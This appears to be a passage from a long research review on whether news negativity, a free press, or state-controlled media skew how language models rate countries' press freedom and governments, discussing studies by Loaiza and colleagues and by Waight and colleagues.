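Later work on Twitter supports the idea that the audience matters. *Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures* found that added negativity increased sharing more for public figures' tweets than for ordinary users' tweets. Like news outlets, public figures tweet mostly to strangers, which may partly explain why studies of outlets' tweets also tend to find an advantage for negative wording.

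### Good political news

Politics might be a special case, since so much political news is bad. In *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter*, Schöne, Parkinson and Goldenberg tested this by comparing reactions to good and bad political events. They collected 346,730 tweets with hashtags mourning Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016 and 278,188 with hashtags celebrating Donald Trump's victory. They also compared reactions to the 2014 unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer shot Michael Brown, and to the 2015 Supreme Court ruling in favour of same-sex marriage.

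Tweets with more negative language got more retweets in all four cases, including the two celebrations. Tweets with more positive language got more retweets only after the marriage ruling, and the effect was smaller than for negative language. The winning side wrote most of the negative tweets in the celebrations. Among those the researchers could classify, conservatives wrote 73% of the ones about Trump's victory and liberals wrote 94% of the ones about marriage. Some recalled past hardships and others insulted opponents. A few used words such as "tears" for joy, but removing those tweets did not change the result.

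The effects were small. On Schöne and colleagues' scale of sharing, tweets differ mostly in whether anyone retweeted them at all. One extra point of negativity (out of four) went with an increase on that scale equivalent to 13 more tweets in every 1,000 getting a first retweet after the marriage ruling, and about four more after Trump's victory. These results are also correlations, so people who write negative tweets may differ in other ways from those who don't.

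Recent evidence from video fits this pattern. *Negativity drives engagement on political TikTok* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which political videos that criticised the opposing party, or used emotional or uncivil language, tended to get more engagement. This was true of both liberal and conservative accounts.

People may also write negative posts for reasons unrelated to the news. The psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson suggests in Harvard Gazette's *Does vitriol make you feel special?* (2026) that they do it partly to stand out, because there are more ways to be negative than to be positive. This could add critical text to the web even if readers didn't particularly prefer it, but Jackson's suggestion concerns what people write themselves rather than which articles they share.

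### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in so many ways at once that their headline figures are hard to compare.

| Source | Measure | Basis for scoring tone | Who published or posted | Subject | Result for negativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robertson and colleagues | Clicks | Word lists, headline | One website | Mixed | More clicks |
| *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* | Clicks | Tone and emotion, headline | 398 news platforms | Mixed | No average effect |
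| Watson and colleagues | Posts linking to an article | Word list, whole article | Users who linked to four newspapers | Mixed | More posts |
| Talaga and colleagues | Reactions, comments, shares | Trained classifier, post | 97 news outlets | Political and other | Fewer reactions and comments |
| Berger and Milkman | Place on most-emailed list | Word list and human raters | One newspaper | Mixed | Positive did better, but anger helped |
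| Hansen and colleagues | Retweets | Word list, tweet | Twitter users | News and other | More for news in one sample |
| Schöne and colleagues | Retweets | Word-based program, tweet | Ordinary Twitter users | Political | More retweets |

The two sets of headline tests are the easiest to reconcile. Both assigned headlines at random and measured clicks, so Upworthy could be one of the sites where negative words attract clicks. Its readers came largely for engaging stories on social media, and the theory about readers' goals would predict that negative words attract such readers. But nobody measured those goals, and readers may have grown more suspicious of provocative headlines since Upworthy's tests ended.

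The two Facebook results are harder to reconcile. Watson and colleagues found that negative articles got about twice as many Facebook posts, while Talaga and colleagues found no clear difference in shares in overlapping years. The most important difference is probably who posted. Watson and colleagues counted posts by anyone who linked to an article, including people who found it on the newspaper's website. Talaga and colleagues counted only engagement with the outlet's own post. If an angry reader copied a link into a political group, only Watson and colleagues would count that post.

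The studies also scored negativity differently. Watson and colleagues used a word list with no neutral category, which labelled about a third of articles negative. Talaga and colleagues used a classifier that labelled a much smaller group negative, and they compared that group with everything else, including neutral posts. Their comparison group may therefore include many articles that the word list would label negative. None of these studies ran both methods on the same articles and counted both kinds of shares, which would show how much each difference matters.

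Two of the studies included the New York Times, which allows a more direct comparison. In 2008 its more positive articles were more likely to reach the most-emailed list, but between 2019 and 2021 its negative articles got more posts on Facebook and Twitter. The simplest explanation is that people send different stories to their relatives than they post in public, though the readers or the newspaper may also have changed between the two periods.

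Negative posts about politics don't always get more engagement. Negative language spread further in tweets about political victories and defeats, but negative political posts by news outlets got fewer reactions than other political posts. Talaga and colleagues' political category includes subjects such as climate change and health care, where there may be no opponent to attack. The evidence for an advantage for negative posts is most consistent where people take sides against a rival party, and much of it comes from the US.

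For a country's reputation, it also matters whether a study varied the wording or the news itself. The headline tests varied only the wording. The studies of articles and Facebook posts compared different stories, and these are the studies whose results on sharing conflict.

Almost none of this evidence comes from countries with heavy censorship. Schöne and colleagues cite Fan and colleagues (2016), who found that anger spread further and faster than joy on Weibo, a Chinese social network. That suggests angry posts also appeal to people in countries that aren't free, but the study covered posts in general rather than political posts, which censors target most.

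Both sides' data suggest that negative news gets more clicks or shares than other news at some outlets and with some audiences. They also suggest that the size of this effect at one outlet is a poor guide to its size, or even its direction, at another.

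## The case that models underrate free countries because their press is critical

Loaiza and colleagues' explanation depends less on whether readers prefer bad news than on whether people can publish it. Long before chatbots existed, human rights scholars worried that a country that lets people report abuses can look worse than one that silences them. Loaiza and colleagues think this problem now affects language models through the text they learn from.

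### How openness could count against a country

Loaiza and colleagues call this idea the democratic dilemma. They take the idea from *Public Awareness of Human Rights* (Heinze and Freedman, 2010), an article about distortions in the mass media.

The amount of text about a country's abuses is the product of three quantities:

text about abuses = number of abuses × chance that an abuse is published × stories per published abuse

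The countries and numbers below are invented.

| | Abuses | Chance of publication | Stories per published abuse | Total stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 10 | 0.9 | 20 | 180 |
| Closed country | 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 25 |

The open country has a tenth as many abuses as the closed country but about seven times as many stories about them. An abuse leads to 18 stories on average in the open country and a quarter of a story in the closed one, a 72-fold difference.

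Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. If foreign newspapers also covered the five abuses that come to light in the closed country, bringing the total to 40 stories on each, the closed country would have 200 stories about abuses, more than the open country. The open country's press also writes more about everything else. Suppose it publishes 20,000 stories of all kinds and the closed country's press publishes 1,000. Without the foreign coverage, abuses would then make up 0.9% of the open country's stories and 2.5% of the closed country's, so a model that learned from the proportion rather than the count would rank the two countries correctly.

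Counting stories also ignores their content. A newspaper report that a minister phoned an editor to kill a story is evidence both that officials pressure the press and that the press can expose that pressure. And a model can learn that a country is closed without a tally of abuses, because human rights groups and foreign newspapers often say so directly.

Heinze's other work suggests that the distortion is less simple. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Professor Eric Heinze featured in Guardian Weekly on coverage of human rights* (2009), he blamed the skew in coverage on human rights taking second place to topics such as war and trade, rather than on political agendas. In *Human Rights*, Heinze (2014) argues that even the most principled journalists distort the subject because they need new stories that keep readers. Rape had long been a problem in India, but the media paid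 attention only after a high-profile scandal. They barely covered years of killing and displacement in the Democratic Republic of Congo because they found the situation too complicated. In the chapter *The Reality and Hyperreality of Human Rights*, Heinze calls the result a "hyper-reality" that excludes some of the world's worst abuses.

If that is right, coverage depends largely on which abuses make a good story. A model trained on that coverage could have a badly distorted picture of the world without being biased against free countries in particular.

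### Do open countries get more coverage of their abuses?

In 2010 the sociologist Wade Cole tested the first link in the argument using foreign news. He was studying the "information paradox", the possibility that more attention to human rights makes abuses look worse than they are. Cole counted how often the New York Times and the Washington Post from 1980 to 2000 mentioned a country within ten words of "human rights". Repressive countries got the most attention. Coverage did not vary systematically with a country's press freedom, its links to international campaigners or the reach of its telephones and other communications.

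Ramos, Ron and Thoms (2007), in *Shaping the Northern Media's Human Rights Coverage, 1986–2000*, studied Economist and Newsweek articles about specific abuses, covering 145 countries. The magazines ran more of these articles about countries that were more repressive, richer or more populous, and about countries that the campaigning group Amnesty International covered more. Political openness seemed to matter in some versions of the analysis but not in others. Neither magazine reported abuses in human rights terms in more than a quarter of the world's countries in any year.

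The finding about wealth suggests another explanation for the pattern that Loaiza and colleagues describe. Ramos and colleagues expected poor countries to get less coverage partly because they have fewer roads, phone lines and foreign news bureaus. Rich countries tend to have freer media, so a model's training data could contain more about abuses in free countries because reporters can reach those countries easily, even if censorship made no difference.

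*The Latin Bias* (Hafner-Burton and Ron, 2013) is a larger analysis, covering 2,301 articles from the same two magazines between 1981 and 2000. It rated free speech on three levels, from complete government censorship to none. Free speech had no statistically significant effect on coverage after adjustment for repression, wealth and other factors. The figures imply that each step towards free speech went with about 20% more stories, but the margin of error runs from 9% fewer to 58% more. Even at 58%, a country with no censorship would get only about two and a half times as many stories as a similar country with complete censorship, far short of the 72-fold difference in the invented example. More democratic governments also got slightly less coverage of their abuses than autocratic ones, other things being equal.

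The raw totals are less clear-cut. China had the most stories (250), followed by the Soviet Union and Russia (154), but the United States came third (105) and the United Kingdom sixth (76). Both magazines have many American readers, and the Economist is based in London, so the US and UK totals may reflect interest in news from home. Guatemala had 54 stories and Ethiopia only four, though both governments had killed on a similar scale and neither country was free. Journalists told Hafner-Burton and Ron that abuses in Latin America got more attention because they were tied to arguments about US foreign policy.

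These three studies are evidence against a large effect of censorship on foreign coverage, but they leave out the domestic press, where censors have the most power. They also miss abuses that journalists described without using the words "human rights", and they cover nothing after 2000, before most of the web existed. The repression they measured was mostly torture, killings and imprisonment. Foreign correspondents may find it harder to notice subtler pressure on editors, which many of the press freedom questions are about.

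There is better evidence that closed countries suppress critical news. In *Filtering Revolution*, Baum and Zhukov compared newspapers from 113 countries during the 2011 uprising in Libya. Newspapers in non-democracies underreported protests, largely ignored the government's atrocities and overreported those by rebels. Newspapers in democracies had the opposite bias. So a closed country's press may hold back criticism of other closed governments as well as its own, but the free press can report some of what it omits. A model trained on all these newspapers would have had plenty of text about the Libyan government's atrocities in its training data.

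Critical text about free countries can also come from abroad. *The War of Ideas* (Liu, Makarin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.4 billion online articles from 176 countries, published between 2015 and 2022. Countries portrayed each other more negatively when their levels of democracy differed more, especially when less democratic countries reported on liberal democracies. State control of the media made this bias stronger. Training on such hostile foreign coverage could lead models to rate free countries lower, even if those countries' own newspapers had no such effect.

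### Six models and 117 questions

Loaiza and colleagues tested six models in early 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4 (which they call ChatGPT) and Google's Gemini 1.5 from the United States; DeepSeek-Chat and Qwen 2.5 from China; Mistral Large from France; and Falcon 180B from the United Arab Emirates (UAE). They asked each model the 117 questions that experts answer for the World Press Freedom Index (WPFI) about each of 180 countries, or 21,060 prompts per model. For example, they asked whether Cameroon's process for licensing broadcasters is transparent. They told the models to reply with only the letter of their answer.

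Most questions had up to five possible answers, ordered from best to worst. When there were five, they earned 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0 points. Loaiza and colleagues averaged the points within each of the index's five categories, then subtracted the experts' score in the 2024 WPFI from the model's. A negative gap means that the model rated the press as less free than the experts did.

| Model | Countries rated below the experts' score | Average gap, in points | Slope of the gap against the experts' score |
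|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 97% | −16.8 | −0.192 |
| Gemini | 96% | −16.8 | −0.329 |
| Qwen | 93% | −16.0 | −0.359 |
| Falcon | 89% | −16.6 | −0.674 |
| Mistral | 87% | −11.9 | −0.320 |
| DeepSeek | 71% | −5.6 | −0.177 |

The paper's abstract gives the share of countries underrated as 71% to 93%, but the higher figures shown here for ChatGPT and Gemini come from its results section.

The last column is the basis for what Loaiza and colleagues call differential misalignment, the tendency to underrate press freedom most where experts rate it highest. To measure it, they fitted a straight line to the gaps, leaving out each model's home country. With all six models pooled, the slope was −0.251, so for every 10 points higher the experts rated a country, the models' scores fell another 2.5 points short. The six models' individual slopes average −0.34. The pooled slope may be shallower because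 it seems to use one overall score per country, while the individual slopes use all five category scores.

Models with this pattern can still tell free countries from closed ones. ChatGPT's line predicts a score of about 63 for a country that experts put at 85, and about 10 for one they put at 20. The first country loses 22 points and the second loses 10, but the first still scores far higher. DeepSeek's line predicts about 74 and 21 for the same two countries. If models only counted stories about abuses, and countries resembled those in the invented example, the closed country should score higher.

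Loaiza and colleagues believe critical coverage is "one of the mechanisms" behind the slope. In an appendix they go a little further and write that their results reinforce the idea that models mirror the availability of critical content. But they did not examine any training text or compare how much critical coverage different countries receive. Their evidence for the mechanism is therefore mainly the slope, and a slope like this can have other causes.

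### Why the slope may not need a special explanation

Suppose two panels of experts rate press freedom in the same countries. Their scores have the same average and spread, but the panels disagree about some countries, so the correlation between their scores is 0.8. Panel B will rate the countries that panel A puts 20 points above average only about 16 points above average, so panel B seems to underrate free countries. But if we instead pick the countries that panel B rates 20 points above average, panel A will rate them only about 16 points above average, and panel A will seem to underrate free countries.

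Neither panel is biased. The countries that one panel scores highest tend to be ones it rated higher than the other panel did, whether through error or a difference of opinion. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It also happens at the bottom of the scale, where each panel seems too generous to the countries that the other rates lowest.

For any two sets of scores, the slope of the gap against the experts' score is:

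slope = correlation × (spread of the model's scores ÷ spread of the experts' scores) − 1

Spread here means the standard deviation. If the two spreads are equal, the slope is the correlation minus 1, which is negative unless the scores are perfectly correlated. To avoid a negative slope, a model's scores would have to be more spread out than the experts', by enough to offset the disagreement.

Loaiza and colleagues do not report the spreads or correlations, but these can be calculated from their published table. Along with each slope, the table contains R², the proportion of the variation in the gap that the line accounts for. For ChatGPT, R² is 0.0719, so the experts' score accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how far ChatGPT departs from it. The rest of the calculation goes as follows, with the variance of the experts' scores (the square of their spread) set to 1:

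1. A slope of −0.192 means that when the experts' score rises by 1 point, ChatGPT's score rises by 0.808 on average. This is also the covariance of the two sets of scores, a measure of how far they move together.
2. The variance that the line accounts for is 0.192 squared, or 0.0369. This is 7.19% of the gap's total variance, which must therefore be about 0.513.
3. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. ChatGPT's own variance is therefore 0.513 − 1 + 1.616, or about 1.13.
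4. The correlation is 0.808 divided by the square root of 1.13, or about 0.76.

So ChatGPT's scores are about 6% more spread out than the experts'. With a correlation of 0.76, they would have to be about 31% more spread out for the slope to be zero. If the spreads had been equal, the slope would have been −0.24, slightly steeper than the one Loaiza and colleagues found.

The pattern also reverses if we sort countries by ChatGPT's scores instead. The slope of the same gap against ChatGPT's score is (1.13 − 0.808) ÷ 1.13, or about +0.28, so the higher ChatGPT rates a country, the less it tends to underrate that country. An analyst who started from this slope could conclude that ChatGPT most underrates the countries it rates as least free.

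The published table labels the predictor variable "LLM Scores", which would reverse the finding but is almost certainly a mistake. A fitted line passes through the averages, so the average gap equals the intercept plus the slope times the predictor's average. For ChatGPT, whose intercept is −6.02, this puts the predictor's average at about 56, and the same calculation gives nearly the same number for the other five models. The models' own average scores ran from about 39 to 51, so the predictor must be the experts' score, as it is in the equation in the paper's methods section.

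The next table repeats the calculation for all six models. Only the first column of numbers comes directly from the paper.

| Model | Slope against the experts' score | Model's variance ÷ experts' variance | Correlation with the experts | Slope against the model's own score | Slope against the average of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.18 | 1.09 | 0.79 | +0.25 | +0.05 |
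| ChatGPT | −0.19 | 1.13 | 0.76 | +0.28 | +0.07 |
| Mistral | −0.32 | 0.87 | 0.73 | +0.22 | −0.08 |
| Gemini | −0.33 | 1.12 | 0.64 | +0.40 | +0.07 |
| Qwen | −0.36 | 1.01 | 0.64 | +0.37 | +0.01 |
| Falcon | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 | +0.52 | −0.28 |

The sign flips for every model. The last column sorts countries by the average of the two scores, so that neither the experts' scores nor the model's alone determine which countries count as free. This comparison is fair if the experts and the model are about equally prone to error. By this measure, five of the six models have almost no tendency to be harsher on freer countries. Falcon still has that tendency, and its scores are much more bunched together than the experts'.

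Falcon's result seems to depend heavily on how the test was set up. Loaiza and colleagues also published slopes for what they label open-ended answers, though their labels for the different versions of the test are inconsistent. In that version Falcon's slope shrinks to −0.28, and its correlation with the experts, calculated the same way, rises from 0.40 to 0.73. Falcon's training text was the same in both versions, so critical news can't explain why the slope shrank by more than half.

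All six slopes in that version lie between −0.21 and −0.28. The models' scores are almost as spread out as the experts', and the correlations range from 0.73 to 0.82. If the spreads were exactly equal, these correlations would produce slopes between −0.18 and −0.27, so ordinary disagreement could account for nearly all of the pattern.

The slope is still accurate as a description. The models' scores fall further below the experts' in countries that the experts rate as freer, and someone who trusted the WPFI completely would be right to call that a larger error. But the slope does not show that anything in the training text made the models rate free countries especially harshly. A model trained on perfectly balanced news could produce the same slope if it were simply wrong about some countries.

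The calculation does not refute the mechanism either. If critical news lowered the ratings of free countries and its absence raised those of closed ones, a model's scores should be closer together than the experts'. Four of the six models' scores are slightly more spread out, but random errors also spread scores out and could be hiding some of this narrowing. Evidence for the mechanism would have to come from another test, such as comparing countries that experts rate equally but that get very different amounts of critical coverage.

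### Home countries

Loaiza and colleagues report that five of the six models favoured the country of the company that built them. A model can favour a country and still rate it below the experts' score. According to figures in the paper's appendix, ChatGPT underrated the United States by about 11 points, compared with its usual 17. DeepSeek rated China nearly 20 points above the WPFI.

The exact sizes of these biases are uncertain because the main text and the appendix give different figures. Falcon's bias towards the UAE is 1.9 points in the text and 18.0 in the appendix. Mistral's bias is 2.3 points towards France in the text and 2.9 points against it in the appendix. The appendix figure fits the paper's statement that Mistral is the exception.

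The slope may explain part of this confusion. The paper's equation for home bias compares a model's gap for its home country with its average gap for other countries. Falcon's line predicts a gap of about +1 for any country that experts score at 30, which is 17.5 points above Falcon's average gap. If experts score the UAE at about that level, Falcon would seem to favour it by nearly 18 points even if it treated the UAE like any other country. Loyalty also can't explain why Qwen, a Chinese model, had one of the two largest biases in favour of the UAE in a smaller version of the test.

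The slope explains little of DeepSeek's favouritism towards China. For a country with an expert score of 25, it accounts for only about 6 of the 26.5 points of favouritism in the appendix. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, a later audit of four models' answers about world leaders, also found that DeepSeek favours China, though DeepSeek rated some Western leaders highly too. Loaiza and colleagues suspect that home bias comes from both training data and post-training, but they tested neither.

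The results for the United States count against the idea that critical news lowers ratings. The country had the third-highest number of abuse stories in Hafner-Burton and Ron's count, and its journalists are free to attack the government in English, the language that most of these models handle best. If the volume of criticism were decisive, models should underrate the United States more than most countries. But in the smaller test, the Western models and Qwen were all biased in its favour, while DeepSeek and Falcon had no significant bias. This is only one country, though, and companies may have trained their models in ways that offset the effect of the news.

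### The general underrating

The finding that models rate press freedom too low on average is much more robust than the slope. Regression to the mean does not affect it, because two sets of scores can disagree about individual countries and still have the same average. The gap also appears in every version of the test, though its size varies. DeepSeek's average gap is 5.6 points in the main results, but the published line for the open-ended version implies about 13, and Gemini's rises from 17 to about 23. Whether DeepSeek is the model closest to the experts therefore depends on how the researchers asked the questions.

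Choosing middling answers can't explain an underrating this large. The experts' average is about 56, so a model that always picked the midpoint would be only about 6 points too low, but ChatGPT was nearly 17 too low. Middling answers could still affect the slope. The third of the five options in the Cameroon question is "No opinion", which would earn 50 points under the scoring rule. A model that often chose it would lower its scores for free countries and raise them for closed ones. Loaiza and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

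Negative news may cause the general underrating, but ordinary reporting bias fits it better than the critical press of free countries does. People are much more likely to write about broadcasting licences when something has gone wrong than when a government awards one fairly. A model that learned from such text might associate any mention of licences, censors or owners with trouble, which could lower scores for open and closed countries alike. Nobody has tested this explanation either.

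Loaiza and colleagues left the WPFI's tally of attacks on journalists out of the models' scores. They expected adding it to lower those scores further. That seems right for dangerous countries, but a country with no recorded attacks would presumably do well on the tally, and its score could rise. The effect would be small, because the tally makes up only a fifteenth of the total. If a model's answers on safety averaged 55 points, a perfect tally would add 3 points to the country's overall score, too little to close most of the gaps. Loaiza and colleagues also report that their results held when they dropped the safety category.

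Other choices in the test could matter more. Loaiza and colleagues did not systematically vary the wording of their prompts, because they wanted to imitate an ordinary user. They shuffled the order of the answers for 22 countries and found no significant change in their results. All six slopes were steeper in that smaller sample, with ChatGPT's nearly twice as steep, but this may be due to the different set of countries rather than the shuffling. They also used only one benchmark, the WPFI. If its experts are too generous, or judge their own countries by different standards, some of the underrating may be the experts' error.

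Loaiza and colleagues worry that models which underrate press freedom could make people trust the media less. They point out that people trust the news more in countries with higher World Press Freedom Index (WPFI) scores, but the link is weak. In 2024 the WPFI accounted for about 9% of the variation in trust across 41 countries, after the researchers removed Finland, Hong Kong, Kenya and Nigeria as outliers. The link is also between trust and how free the press is, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a chatbot misjudges that freedom.

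Loaiza and colleagues posted their paper in June 2025, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the size of the underrating in current chatbots is unknown. The closest later study is the Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics*, which examines how the free versions of eight chatbots describe sensitive political topics in 15 countries with different levels of press freedom. It assesses the accuracy, balance and tone of written answers, so its results can't confirm or correct a score on the WPFI questionnaire. Studies that look more directly at training text, such as *State media control influences large language models* (2026), have focused on what governments publish rather than on what a free press reveals.

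## The case that state-controlled media skew models more

A government that controls the media can improve its image by suppressing criticism and publishing praise. Loaiza and colleagues discuss the missing criticism but say little about the praise. In *State media control influences large language models*, a *Nature* paper from May 2026, Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and five colleagues at US universities argue that both already affect commercial chatbots. In their view, training data includes text that governments write or approve but not text they suppress, which makes models more favourable to those governments, especially in their countries' own languages.

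### Adding praise and removing criticism

Both accounts predict that closed countries will look better than they should compared with free ones. They differ on the main source of the distortion, as an invented example can show.

Suppose that, without state control, there would be 300 critical documents about a country's president in its language and 200 favourable ones. If censors remove 270 of the critical documents, about seven favourable ones remain for each critical one. If the government instead leaves its critics alone and places 500 favourable articles in newspapers, the ratio is a little over two to one. If it does both, the ratio is 23 to one. A model trained on this text could then rate the closed country higher relative to free countries, even though no article about them has changed.

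The accounts lead to different expectations about what researchers should find.

| Evidence | If criticism of free countries is the main cause | If state-supplied text and censorship are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Training text about closed governments | Little about their abuses | A lot that repeats official wording |
| Answers about a free country in its own language, compared with English | Clearly less favourable | About the same |
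| Answers about a closed country in its own language, compared with English | The same or somewhat more favourable | Clearly more favourable |
| Extra training on state-written articles | No particular prediction | More favourable answers |

The predictions about language assume that a country's press writes mostly in the country's own language and that a model relies more on text in the language of the question. The predictions also overlap because both accounts involve censorship, so evidence that a model learned from official praise helps more to distinguish the accounts than evidence that it lacked criticism.

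### Official wording in the training data

Waight and colleagues studied China in most detail because they could trace part of what its government tells newspapers to print. They use the term "state-coordinated media" for news that a government scripts or selects, whichever outlet carries it. Their collection contained 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had linked to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political ideas.

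The researchers searched for text from state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, an open training corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens from web crawls, including about 189 million documents in Chinese. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. Two research assistants checked a sample of matched pairs. Even among pairs that barely qualified, one assistant judged that 86% showed copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

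About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched official wording. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the rate was between 3% and 24%. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. Official wording is therefore most common in the documents from which a model would learn to answer questions about China's government.

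*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article for a general audience in Good Authority, describes state-produced news as 41 times more common in a training corpus than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure compares documents that share wording with state media to documents with a Wikipedia web address. The ratio fell to about 12 when the researchers also counted Wikipedia documents by shared wording.

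Only about 12% of the documents that matched state-coordinated articles came from a known government or news website. The sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. A developer who excluded government sites from a corpus would therefore keep most of this text. Most of the matching documents shared only some passages with a state-coordinated article, often because one web page combined several unrelated items.

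A match shows that official wording has spread, but not that the document praises anyone. A company notice that repeats a party slogan counts as much as a tribute to Xi. However, the researchers could identify only some of the state-influenced articles, so they think 1.64% is too low.

State media may also be easier for AI companies to collect. The think tank FDD (2026) points out that prominent Western outlets often charge readers and block AI companies' crawlers, while state media are free to read.

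Because the training data of ChatGPT and Claude are secret, Waight and colleagues looked for signs that these models had memorized official text. They selected about 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and another 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the models produced something close to the last ten. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

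The general web phrases were even more predictable than the official ones, though many official phrases are lists of slogans, such as the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Two Upholds", that might be easy to guess. In CulturaX, 44% of the general phrases had only one continuation, compared with about 6% of the official ones. The published examples of general phrases are mostly copyright notices and disclaimers that websites copy from one another.

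The test is good evidence that commercial models were trained on official text. It is weaker evidence of how they judge governments, because a model can complete a slogan correctly and still describe the government behind it as repressive.

### Training a model on scripted news

To find out whether official text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave extra training to Llama 2, a model from Meta with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text:

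- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, similar to the scripted ones in broad topic, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX, excluding any that resembled state-coordinated media

Each copy then went through the same post-training in English. The researchers asked the copies 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer of a Llama 2 model without the extra training. A copy retrained on only 6,400 scripted examples gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time.

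A result of 50% would have meant no difference. The 80% figure measures how often the retrained model's answer was more favourable, not by how much, but some changes were large. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on general web pages both answered that it was. After training on 64,000 scripted examples, the model answered that China was a democracy.

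Other answers changed less. The original model already described China's local elections as fair "to a certain extent", and all three retrained copies called them fair and just. The copy trained on unscripted news also said the elections had some problems, and the copy trained on general web pages wrongly described the system as multi-party.

All three kinds of text made the model more favourable to China, though scripted news had the largest effect. Part of the change must come from something the Chinese texts share, which could include ordinary patriotism. But the state influenced the comparison texts too. The unscripted articles came from state-controlled newspapers, and the web pages came largely from an internet that the government censors. The experiment shows that scripts have an extra effect, but it can't show how Chinese text would affect a model if the government left writers alone.

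It also tests only the effect of adding praise. Good Authority attributes the pattern in countries such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam partly to missing criticism, but none of the six studies restored suppressed criticism to a corpus to see whether a model's answers became harsher.

One of the paper's referees objected that commercial models are trained on a far more varied mix of text, in which propaganda is a small part. Waight and colleagues replied that propaganda makes up a larger share of Chinese text about leaders and institutions, but they accepted that their experiment could not reproduce commercial training. Another limitation they named is that Llama 2 was trained on the scripted news after all its original training text, and text that comes late in training tends to influence a model more.

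The effect of the extra training on Chinese text also depended on post-training, and was smaller when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese. The main result held for a newer model, Llama 3.1, so it is not specific to one version of Llama. Together, these checks make it likely that official text can shift a model's answers, but they give no reliable estimate of how far it has shifted ChatGPT's.

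### The same question in two languages

Training on scripted news changed the model's answers most in Chinese. The effect was also clear in Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese, but weaker in English. This pattern suggested a way to look for the influence of state media in commercial models, which outsiders can't retrain. If a model learned a flattering picture of China from Chinese text, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

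The comparison works by cancelling out whatever the two answers have in common. Suppose an answer's tone depends on the government's actual record, the model's general slant and the training text in the language of the question. The record is the same in both languages, and so is the general slant, which leaves:

difference in tone = effect of Chinese text − effect of English text

English is a practical baseline because it makes up most of the training data. But the gap between a model's answers in English and in another language can't show whether either answer is accurate. If a fair score for a government is 20 out of 100, a model that gives it 10 in English and 18 in Chinese is too low in both languages, and a model that gives it 25 and 33 is too high in both. Both models have a gap of 8 points. A third model that gives the government 60 in both languages has no gap, although it is the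 least accurate.

Waight and colleagues' results are compatible with Loaiza and colleagues' finding that models underrate press freedom. A model could rate Vietnam below the experts' score and still describe its government more favourably in Vietnamese than in English. We can't compare the sizes of the two effects, because Loaiza and colleagues measured points on an expert index, while Waight and colleagues counted how often one answer was more favourable than another. Nobody has measured both on the same scale, so the claim that state media cause the larger distortion remains an inference.

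In the first of these tests, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to political questions. They read both answers in the same language, after translation, so they could not tell which language the question had been asked in. They chose the answer originally in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

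That second average includes some questions about other countries where the assistants clearly preferred the Chinese answer and some where they clearly preferred the English one. So the language of the question may affect those answers too, in directions that roughly cancel out.

The researchers then used GPT-4o and Claude Opus as judges, which allowed them to compare more models.

| Model | How often its Chinese answer was more favourable to China |
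|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The models also tended to describe Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, with results between 53.5% and 77.8%. This fits the state-media explanation better than patriotism alone, because patriotism should raise only China's rating, while China's state media also have reasons to cover friendly governments favourably. However, people in China may also think well of Russia for their own reasons.

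The gap also appeared with prompts the researchers did not write. These were 822 prompts about Xi or the Communist Party that people had sent to ChatGPT through a public research project, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. But such prompts seem to be rare, since only about 1.7% of the project's Chinese-language conversations began with a request about Chinese politics. Nearly half of those requests asked the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay, and about 30% asked for information or an opinion.

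### Thirty-seven countries

To see whether the pattern held beyond China, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a national language. One government's control of the media could affect much of the text in such a language, unlike in Arabic or Spanish, which many countries share. In early 2025, the researchers asked four GPT and Claude models roughly 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English. They used press freedom scores from the World Press Freedom Index.

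The less free a country's press was, the more the models' answers in its language favoured it compared with their answers in English. Only ten of the 37 countries fell into the two lowest categories of the World Press Freedom Index (WPFI), and one of them was India, whose low ranking is disputed. But the pattern also held for most measures of censorship and free expression from V-Dem, a research project that surveys experts about democracy. It was weaker for governments' technical ability to censor the internet, which makes sense because a country such as Haiti can have a restricted press without a government that can block websites.

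About one question in eight was about opposition politicians, whom state media have little reason to praise. Answers to these questions are a poor measure of support for the government, but including them probably weakened the overall pattern rather than creating it.

In the six freest countries (Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Estonia and Lithuania), the Claude models' answers were about equally favourable in English and the local language, while the GPT models' answers tended to be slightly less favourable in the local language. Waight and colleagues link this to earlier research suggesting that competition between news outlets can create demand for negative news. This is the closest their paper comes to supporting Loaiza and colleagues, but they did not test the link. English-language writing about the Nordic countries may also be unusually flattering, which would make local-language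 answers seem harsh even if the local press were no more negative than any other.

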